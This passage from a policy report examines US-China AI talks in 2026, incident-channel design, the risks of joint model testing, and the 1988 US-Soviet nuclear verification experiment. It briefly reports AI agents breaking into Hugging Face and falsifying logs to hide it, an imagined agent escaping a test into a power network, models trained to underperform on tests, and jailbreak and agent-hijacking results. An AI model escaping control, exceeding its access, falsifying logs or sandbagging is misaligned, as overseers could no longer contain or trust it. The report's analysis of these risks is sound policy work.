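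AI was one of many topics at the meeting, which a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman described as the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), he covered tariff reductions, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, then said in one sentence that the two sides had also held their first dialogue on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI the headline but also presents the exchanges as part of trade consultations. Because finance and trade officials run the dialogue, it may have difficulty getting as far as testing methods.

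The New York talks were another exchange of views, but they went better than the Geneva talks in that the American side brought a specific proposal, and the two presidents accepted it in some form within days.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. In an article published as the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote that the presidents had finished "without a formal AI agreement". Both governments then published lists of what the leaders had agreed, and both lists included AI. The two texts are similar but not identical.

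| | China's version | America's version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-US AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Nearly the same |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | Nearly the same |
| Term for the technology | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence |

The US and Chinese accounts differed most obviously in what they called the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese official sources did not adopt the phrase. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI" throughout, as does Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through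 inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), published three days later.

The Trump administration seems to use "super intelligence" to mean all AI. This is mostly harmless, but it could cause trouble if anyone tries to define which incidents the channel covers. The term ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human, and a channel limited to incidents involving such systems might cover nothing that exists yet. The problem would arise only if a lawyer or a later administration read the words literally.

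Sources differ on which meeting was the first. The Associated Press called the 2024 Geneva talks "inaugural". Some press reports used that word for the November talks, possibly counting from the agreement to set up a dialogue, although the Chinese commerce ministry had already called the New York talks the first. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the "next exchange" would take place in November, and Xinhua wrote of the "next round". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that, according to the White House, the dialogue "will meet by November".

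All of these counts are defensible, but the official one is less flattering than it looks. If New York was round one, the dialogue's first round was one item in a trade negotiation, held before the presidents had formally established it. If November was to be round one, the two countries had gone more than two years since Geneva without a meeting devoted to AI.

China's version also omits the phrase about national security that Bessent had used in New York. Xinhua's wording, "AI-related incidents", could cover far more than Bessent's, though Beijing could also interpret it much more narrowly.

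### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Testing was first mentioned publicly on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.com. He also expected them to exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command. He warned against illusions about the countries' differences and said the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

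This was the most ambitious official statement about testing during the talks, but it was vague. As in the invented agreement between Ardia and Belmor, "best practices" could mean working tests or only slides. Bessent said "expect", and the September texts that both governments had approved contained nothing about testing, so he may have been describing something Chinese officials had accepted in private, or only what the American side hoped to raise.

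Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Relations were warm in public but tense underneath. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's summary of the meeting mentioned chips, which had been China's main issue at the Geneva talks. The White House had not published its own summary when CNA's analysis appeared.

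The American account therefore came only from television interviews and a press conference. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

The Chinese wording was more cautious. Xinhua reported that Xi had urged Trump to work with China to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The reported remark did not mention weapons or armies. The Chinese embassy in Washington used almost the same words that week. Bessent may have accurately reported what the two men said, but Beijing did not put the military part in writing.

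Bessent's account of the understanding gives it two different scopes. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Under the second rule, a minor action could be fully automatic. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

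Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on whatever an AI system recommends. Humans would then have very little influence on decisions, even if they were involved in every one.

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. In an interview with Fox News, he said that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons and would work on sensible rules, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. The embassy's statement, which UDN quotes, called for communication and coordination but did not mention rules.

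It is hard to know how seriously to take the announced joint rule, which neither government has yet written down. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because they might make the United States lose its lead. During the Shenzhen trip, he still promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" AI. He may have changed his mind, and KJZZ connects the announcement with a series of technical outages that had led him to replace his cyber director.

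None of these accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mentions an exchange of testing practices. The meeting produced political statements, one of them potentially important, but no progress toward cooperation on testing.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The September agreement had promised another exchange of views in November, and it is unclear whether there was one.

The Shenzhen summit may have been the exchange. Before the summit, VOA wrote that the next round would probably take place around or during it, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described the presidents' meeting as AI safety talks. If the summit was the exchange, AI got only part of one hour, because the presidents also discussed trade, farming and Iran. That would have been too little time to go through testing methods.

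The other possibility is a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It said their teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants, online and in person, within the trade consultations. This seems to be the only report with that date. The date is also slightly odd, since it was the day after Thanksgiving, when much of Washington is on holiday.

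By 4 December no English-language outlet appears to have reported that the meeting took place. That alone is weak evidence that it didn't, but China's commerce ministry had publicised other recent talks quickly. The agricultural working group of the new Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the next day the ministry called the talks "candid, in-depth, and constructive", according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The ministry had also announced the September AI dialogue within four days. If it had held another on 27 November, it would probably have said so by 4 December.

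The two sides may have postponed the meeting, or held it quietly with only a short notice in Chinese. No list of participants or agreement on testing has been made public, so as far as the public can tell, what Bessent expected has not happened. The presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion for an announcement.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that both sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as agricultural trade, to show results and build trust. Even if the AI meeting did happen, an AI working group would have to agree on what to measure before it could show results, whereas a farm working group can count soybeans.

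### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete promise. Neither has publicly described how it would work, so the best guide is what outside experts think it requires.

The channel needs a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, suggested three candidates to AFP: a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI, and a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The channel would probably work much better for accidents, because a government whose company has lost control of an AI agent has good reason to say so before the other side retaliates, while a government that has launched an attack will not report it. Attacks by criminals or terrorists fall in between, because both governments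 might want to stop them but each might suspect the other of being behind them.

It also needs a threshold for how serious an incident must be before officials report it. Two experts who spoke to VOA suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

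| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a foreign website and do no damage | Report | Don't report |
| An accidental AI-driven attack shuts a hospital | Report | Report |
| AI trading systems cause a market crash | Don't report | Report |
| Thieves steal a leading model | Don't report | Don't report until it causes harm |

Incidents of the kind described in the first row have already occurred. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Another OpenAI agent got into the Australian health data portal. Neither victim was Chinese, and Chan's threshold would probably have excluded both incidents unless the damage was serious. Triolo's threshold would have included them if they had happened in China.

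A low threshold for using the line produces more calls, mostly about trivial incidents. Officials may stop paying attention, or may worry that each report makes their own companies look careless. With a high threshold, the line might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked or who would answer. The lower threshold seems better for at least the first year or two, because the two governments have little experience with this and minor incidents would give staff practice.

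Triolo argued that both countries would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't noticed or has kept to itself. Even an honest company may need time to find out what happened, since the Hugging Face agents falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing.

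In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from an American company's test on a Monday morning and gets into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The company takes 24 hours to notice and another 12 to confirm that the agent is its own. American officials then take six hours to decide that the incident meets the threshold, and their Chinese contact takes two more to reach the people deciding how to respond.

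The warning arrives after 44 hours, and the two governments account for only eight of them. Even if they passed it on by telephone with no delay at either end, the Chinese side would still be looking at an intrusion from American servers for a day and a half before hearing from them. Requiring companies to monitor their agents closely and report suspected escapes within an hour would help far more.

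Beijing could shorten the wait by using the channel to ask Washington about the intrusion. If Chinese engineers saw it on Monday morning, an official could call Washington to report it, and Washington could tell its AI companies to check their systems. Bessent had mentioned only alerts, but the September texts refer to a communication channel, which could be used for questions as well as warnings.

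Triolo said the channel would probably require dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would have to judge quickly whether an explanation from the other side made sense. Sisson added that both leaders should hear promptly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure, so the staff would also need a way to reach the leaders.

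### How much could it achieve?

The researcher Christopher LaRoche called the hotline "a step in the right direction" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that it is currently unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if an incident like the OpenAI break-ins happened again and agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

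This is the best argument for the channel, but a phone call solves only part of the problem, because an attacker would also claim it was an accident. To be believed, the American side in the electricity case would have to give the Chinese something they could check, such as the addresses the agent was using and a record of its commands, and then shut the agent down while they watched. Some of that information would be sensitive. Triolo thought a channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected the information they shared.

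Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve discussions with China, but that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for November was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, was the most doubtful. He said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

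Chan thinks the American lead in AI makes Washington relaxed enough to talk, while McGuire thinks the lead is too small for Beijing to accept. Both can be right, since Chan is mainly describing American motives and McGuire Chinese ones. But if Chinese models drew level, Chan's reasoning suggests that Trump would become less willing to talk, while McGuire's suggests that China might have less to lose from cooperating.

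Events since September fit McGuire's view fairly well. In Shenzhen, the two sides added spoken understandings but published no text on the channel or on testing, and the follow-up meeting either did not happen or left no public record. But only two months have passed, and setting up domestic reporting alone could take much longer, even for governments on good terms. McGuire's estimate would look too low if the two countries published a definition of an incident and named the offices responsible, or if one side gave the other a working test.

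## Can rivals test AI models together without giving away secrets?

If the United States and China exchange testing practices, as Bessent said he expected, both will have to decide how much to reveal. A good test of a dangerous ability contains knowledge about that ability, which a rival might find more useful than the test itself. The United States faced a version of this problem in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites without revealing how their bombs worked.

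### What a government risks

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a government that works on AI safety with a rival. One is that the research makes AI more capable everywhere. Some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also improve the model's performance.

One country may also gain more from joint testing than the other, which mainly worries the country in the lead. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. One of their techniques, telling the model to think step by step, raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some models. A tester who shares a technique like this helps the rival improve its own models.

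Joint work can also expose secrets that are not about AI. To estimate how much damage a model could do to a country's computer networks, testers may need to know where those networks are weak. Finally, a rival could use its access to do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

Governments have sometimes shared safety technology with rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues write that this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. They suggest that a country might similarly share a technique that reliably stops AI systems from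 copying or improving themselves without human approval. That would work only if the technique could be separated from the model as easily as the early locks were from the weapons, which is far from certain.

### Which kinds of research look safest

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against the four risks.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival gains more | Sensitive information exposed | Chance to do harm |
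|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking a claim that someone has already made. For example, it could mean confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data, rather than investigating what data the developer used. The partners can agree beforehand which facts to check, so the check doesn't have to reveal anything else. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way. Its members could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

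Verification still carries some risk. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see its security systems, and a partner who helps build the checking equipment could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a company should do when a model passes a danger threshold. They rate as safest because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main problem is political, since governments and companies often push for standards that favour them.

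Evaluations are a riskier area for cooperation because tests of biological or cyber abilities need specialist knowledge. But the category is very broad, and some work in it exposes hardly anything, such as testing whether a model spreads false information or doing general research on making tests reliable. Infrastructure, the other riskier area, also includes harmless tools like Inspect, the free British testing framework. The paper stresses that governments shouldn't avoid either area altogether.

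The paper's ratings are judgements, without probabilities or estimates of damage. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but the paper also leaves out the benefits, which makes its ranking hard to use by itself. Two governments could spend years on a protocol that reveals no secrets but brings no benefit. A test of biological abilities is riskier, but it might show that a model is about to give dangerous help to thousands of people.

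It would also be more useful to compare each risk with what the rival could learn anyway. Sharing a trick for getting better answers out of a model gives nothing away if the trick is already in a published paper, but it may give away a lot if only one institute knows it.

Verification also needs a claim or a rule to check. The clearest limit that the United States and China have agreed on is human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to let the other's inspectors into its nuclear command systems. The two governments have announced no joint limit on the abilities of AI models themselves, so for now a shared method of testing claims about models would have few rules to check.

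### What both countries say they worry about

Rivals can share a test only if they want to test for the same thing. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents included laws, standards, official guidance, company white papers and the technical papers that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own public.

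The researchers read the documents in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two of them then judged separately how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that most of it diverged. The researchers didn't measure how consistently different people applied the labels, so another team might have judged some cases differently.

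| Overlap | Risks | Ways of managing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

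The strong overlaps don't help much, since all governments want reliable AI. The overlap is only "moderate" on evaluations and dangerous capabilities, the subjects that matter most for joint testing.

American and Chinese officials could agree to "test for biological risk" and then test for different things. In the American documents, the question was whether a model would make building a weapon easier than it already was with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as a category of forbidden content, grouped with gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped them. A model that refuses to discuss a banned subject would pass a content test, but it might still be very helpful to someone who asked about the same work in innocent terms.

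The study is also somewhat dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by Biden that Trump later rescinded. The researchers expected considerable continuity between the two administrations. Bessent's remarks suggest they were at least right that testing would remain a possible subject for talks.

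They recommend that the two governments discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security, including which abilities to test and what results should cause alarm. The governments can follow both this recommendation and the seemingly opposite advice from Bucknall and colleagues if they agree on the subjects and thresholds, which is work on protocols, and keep the test material to themselves. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers.

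### One biology test and what to share of it

Ardia, the invented country with the leading AI companies, has a rival, Corvia, with strong AI companies of its own. Each country has an institute that wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Each institute writes 200 questions about ordinary laboratory problems, such as why a harmless culture failed to grow, instead of asking its model about weapons. The institutes assume that a model that can solve these problems could also help with dangerous ones. Each institute also gives the questions to students with internet access, to see what the model adds.

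The institutes could share their testing procedures, meaning how many questions they use, how they grade the answers, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has, and who the students are. Each side would learn how thorough the other's testers are. It might also pick up a trick for getting better answers from a model, unless the other side left it out. Neither would learn any biology or have any evidence yet about the other's model.

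Ardia might report that its unreleased model scored 62%, and Corvia that its own scored 30%. Each would learn roughly how advanced the other's model was, which would interest its military planners. But they would learn very little about safety. Corvia's 30% could mean that its model is weak, that the questions were hard or that the testers made little effort. Corvia could also have invented the score.

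If both institutes used the same questions, their scores would be easier to compare. The harmless questions in this example would reveal little, but an institute's most informative questions probably deal with the steps at which most would-be attackers fail. A collection of those would show a rival or a thief which steps are hard. Sharing questions also spoils them, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to answer them correctly or to get them wrong on purpose.

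Ardia could give Corvia a copy of the model's weights. Corvia's testers could then run any test they liked, but they could also remove the safeguards and keep the copy forever. Alternatively, Ardia could keep the model on its own computers and let Corvia's testers send it questions. The testers would get their own evidence without getting the model, but Ardia could read their questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private, which might eventually solve this privacy problem. Corvia would also need some assurance that the model answering its questions was the one Ardia planned to release.

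The table ranks the options for this kind of test, where 1 is the least exposure and the most valuable evidence.

| What the institutes share | Exposure | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 1 | 4 |
| Scores | 2 | 5 |
| Access to the model on its owner's computers | 3 | 2 |
| Questions | 4 | 3 |
| A copy of the model | 5 | 1 |

The ranking is a judgement and would change with the subject. In a test for false information, the questions would rank near the top because they would contain almost nothing to steal.

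The best arrangement for two rivals is probably to share the test procedure and the scores, and to test models that are already public. Suppose Corvia publishes the weights of its model and repeats its claim of 30%. Ardia follows the shared procedure with its own 200 secret questions and gets 48%. The standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so a gap of 18 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

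Ardia's questions may have been easier. To find out, both institutes run their questions on an older public model from a third country. If the scores are similar, the two sets of questions are probably about equally hard, and Corvia has either tested its own model badly or misreported the result. Ardia learns this without seeing Corvia's questions or revealing its own.

The two institutes would still have to rule out differences in their software, which moved one score by more than 20 points when South Korea and Singapore ran identical tasks. The older model would also help with this. American and Soviet scientists relied on similar calibration.

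### The explosions of 1988

#### A limit that nobody could agree how to measure

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A second treaty, signed in 1976, extended the limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. Both governments said they were observing the treaties, but the US Senate did not approve them until 1990.

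The public reason for the delay was that some senators doubted the United States could measure the size of a Soviet explosion from thousands of miles away. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The Politics of Verification* that this was largely a pretext, and that officials who opposed any further limits on testing exaggerated the technical problems. Both authors wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned on the issue. Their account of the politics is therefore partisan, but they explain the measurements in enough detail for readers to check much of the reasoning.

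The Soviet Union preferred to measure explosions by the waves they send through the ground. Seismic stations around the world record the waves, and scientists average the readings into a magnitude. They then convert it into an explosive force, or yield, with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

A and B are constants worked out from those past explosions. The correction caused much of the trouble. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens the waves more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. The Americans knew about the problem early on. When they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

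In 1977 a panel of American experts accepted that the estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it didn't want to risk underestimating a Soviet explosion. According to van der Vink and Paine, this is why the American government spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error would explain.

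The seismic method was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of two. If a bomb had a yield of 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. Defense officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of measuring 600 or more, so a government that wanted to cheat couldn't count on the error being in its favour.

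Scientists could also reduce the error by combining different types of wave. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). For three methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, the combined factor is about 1.5.

#### A cable next to the bomb

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drilled a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb went off, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Instruments measured the speed of the shock wave by recording how fast the cable got shorter, and scientists calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

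The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but this depended on knowing the site very well. An error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable could put the estimate off by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on which cable readings the scientists used. For one American test of 62 kilotons, readings over 4.5 milliseconds gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a slightly shorter period gave 60. The scientists needed experience of similar tests to know which period to use. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as good as CORRTEX.

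The physicist Lamb described methods like CORRTEX as more intrusive than seismic ones because foreign technicians had to work beside a nuclear weapon. This made the Soviet government reluctant to accept them. In September 1987, the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in principle to try out ways of measuring explosions but did not settle on the method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They settled the method in December. Each side would set off a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own site, and the other side could measure it.

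#### What each side protected

The rules for the Joint Verification Experiment filled 105 pages. They let each country use both methods at both sites and required the countries to share the results. Soviet officials would reconsider their opposition to CORRTEX only if it could measure the size of a bomb without revealing how the other side had built it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* described the preparations on the day before the first explosion. Soviet technicians had been in Nevada since April, and 45 of them were there by August. Americans could enter the Soviet camp only by invitation. The bomb lay 2,020 feet underground. A fence surrounded the cables running towards it from the Soviet instruments, and signs warned that guards could use deadly force. The United States carried out six other nuclear tests during the Soviet team's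 stay, and confined the visitors to the small town of Mercury each time.

The bomb's only purpose was to give the scientists something to measure. This was a sensible precaution, because a weapons experiment would have involved far more secrets.

The agreement also let each side search the visitors' luggage. In July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that belonged to three Americans. The State Department called it a misunderstanding, but said the three wouldn't be going back. The partners carried on, probably because the rules already covered this kind of problem.

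The United States and the Soviet Union shared other information freely. On 28 June each gave the other the yields, locations and seismic records of five past explosions. Troy Wade, the acting head of the American weapons programme, said his country had never seen Soviet yields before. The data let each side adjust its seismic formula to the other's rock, which may have been as useful as the new explosions. The two countries also exchanged rock samples from their testing areas. Soviet officials let American military transport planes land at the test site, and invited the American team to drill its hole with its own rig.

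#### What the scientists found

The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

| Explosion | Measured by cable | Measured by seismic waves |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 155 and 163 kilotons | 140 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | Very close to the 113-kiloton seismic estimate | 113 and 118 kilotons |

The first row comes from press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite: the *Washington Post* for the cables, and the Soviet news agency TASS for the seismic figure. If the reports are right, the cables, which the Americans trusted, put an American bomb over the treaty limit, while the seismic estimate, which they distrusted, put it under. But with an error factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton bomb can easily produce a reading of 163, so the cables had worked about as well as promised and the United States had probably kept to the limit.

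*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined two kinds of seismic wave to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, which it describes as very close to the on-site measurements. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) got 118 kilotons from four stations within 750 kilometres of the site. The agreement is impressive, but it rests on one explosion. Sykes and Ekstrom give an error factor of 1.62 at the 95% level, so the true yield could have been anywhere from about 70 to 183 kilotons. That uncertainty is much smaller than a factor of two, but still too large for the estimate to prove by itself that the bomb was below the limit.

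The American government didn't publish the measurements of the Soviet explosion, although a Soviet official reportedly said his side had no objection. Campaigners sued for the data and lost after the Soviet Union dissolved. So the two governments had shared results that at least one of them kept from its own public.

#### What it did for the treaties

The United States wanted to persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX. On the day of the Nevada test, the administration said it hoped to give the Soviets the information they needed to do so (Reagan Library, 1988). Four weeks later, on the day of the second explosion, it declared in another statement that the experiments had shown the method to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988), though it could hardly have finished analysing the results by then.

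The persuasion worked. In February 1990 the American government stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and wrote only that past evidence "suggested" some tests had been too large. In June the two governments signed new rules for verifying both treaties, including on-site measurement, and on 25 September the Senate approved the treaties unanimously.

The practical effect was limited. Both countries had said for years that they were keeping to the limit, and more accurate missiles had made very large bombs less important. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate vote, so the Americans had almost no chance to use their cables there. Van der Vink and Paine think the exercise delayed a complete ban on testing, because CORRTEX needs months of preparation by both sides and can't detect a secret explosion. They quote a former defense official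 who wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage.

Even if they are right about the motives, the experiment showed that two hostile governments could design a test together, run it at their most secret sites and get useful results without revealing how their weapons worked. This was joint testing on the five-step scale, and the United States and China have not come close to that with AI.

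It also complicates the risk ratings. A ranking based only on exposure would have rated seismic stations far safer than a cable beside a bomb. The Soviet government nevertheless allowed the cable, and the treaties were ratified only after it did. If van der Vink and Paine are right, good seismic measurements would have been enough technically, but they weren't enough to convince the necessary officials and senators.

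### Where the comparison fails

The Soviet visitors left Nevada with cable readings, which can't be used to build a bomb, but a visiting tester who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Rivals could avoid this by keeping the model on its owner's computers, as in the example of Ardia and Corvia, but if a security mistake let the weights leak, the leak couldn't be undone.

An AI model can also change after it is tested, whereas an explosion happens once and its yield is fixed. A developer can retrain a model the day after a test, give it new tools or remove its safeguards, and the old results may no longer apply. Testers could record a digital fingerprint of the weights to detect later changes to them. But the fingerprint would not show whether a change mattered, and developers change their models all the time for good reasons. A useful agreement would need to specify which changes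 require a new test.

The treaty limited a single quantity, which physicists could measure in kilotons, but no such quantity exists for the danger of an AI model. Testers can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it, but if it fails, they may not have tried hard enough. A developer that wants its model to look harmless can also train it to do badly in tests, whereas errors in seismology were as likely to overstate the size of an oversized bomb as to understate it.

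Training an AI model is also easier to hide than testing a nuclear bomb, because seismic stations around the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion but not a training run. And in 1988 each government owned the bomb it exploded, while today's leading models mostly belong to companies, which would have to agree to a foreign inspection or be ordered by their government to accept one.

Some of the 1988 methods would still apply. Two governments could build or choose a model with no commercial or military value just for the experiment, and hide a few weaknesses in it for the other side's testers to find. They could begin with data on old models, as the Americans and Soviets did with data on old explosions. They could also agree in advance on how to handle mistakes, such as shipping the wrong item.

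### Testing without permission

A government can already test a rival's AI models from outside, much as it can use seismic monitoring to detect a rival's nuclear tests. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so testers can download the models and run them on their own computers. The developer can't see the questions, substitute a safer model, or refuse the test. Testers can also check how easily the safeguards can be removed, which matters because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them.

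CAISI published an evaluation of this kind in September 2025, comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones. It reported that AI agents built on the most secure of the three were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American comparison models complied with 8%.

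Differences that large are unlikely to come from small choices in the test, and companies choosing a model would want to know about them. CAISI found them without any dialogue with Beijing. This undermines the strongest possible claim for a testing agreement, that the two countries would otherwise know nothing about each other's models.

CAISI's parent department also runs the export controls against China, so Chinese officials have an obvious reason to dismiss its findings. They would find it harder to dismiss a result from a procedure they had helped write. The same would be true for American officials if a Chinese institute reported dangerous flaws in an American model.

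Outside testing also comes too late to affect the release, and it doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use or sells only as a service without releasing the weights. American testers can examine the weights of many Chinese models, but the best American models are mostly closed, so Chinese testers can at most send them questions through an ordinary account, if the company allows it. China therefore has more to gain from an agreement on access, and the United States has more reason to refuse one.

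An agreement to calibrate tests would be more even. If both countries ran their own secret questions on the same few public models and exchanged the scores, each would find out whether the other's tests were harder or easier than its own. That would help each country interpret the other's later reports, including warnings about models it had never seen. Neither would have to reveal a question, a technique or an unreleased model. The work would take a few weeks of staff time, and either country might be embarrassed to learn that its rival's testers had found something its own had missed.

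## How do mandate, independence and resources affect what a dialogue delivers?

Even calibrating their tests against each other would require the United States and China to pick people who can run tests, give them the task and let them share the scores. The American and British governments did all this in 2024, but the United States and China have not announced any of these steps.

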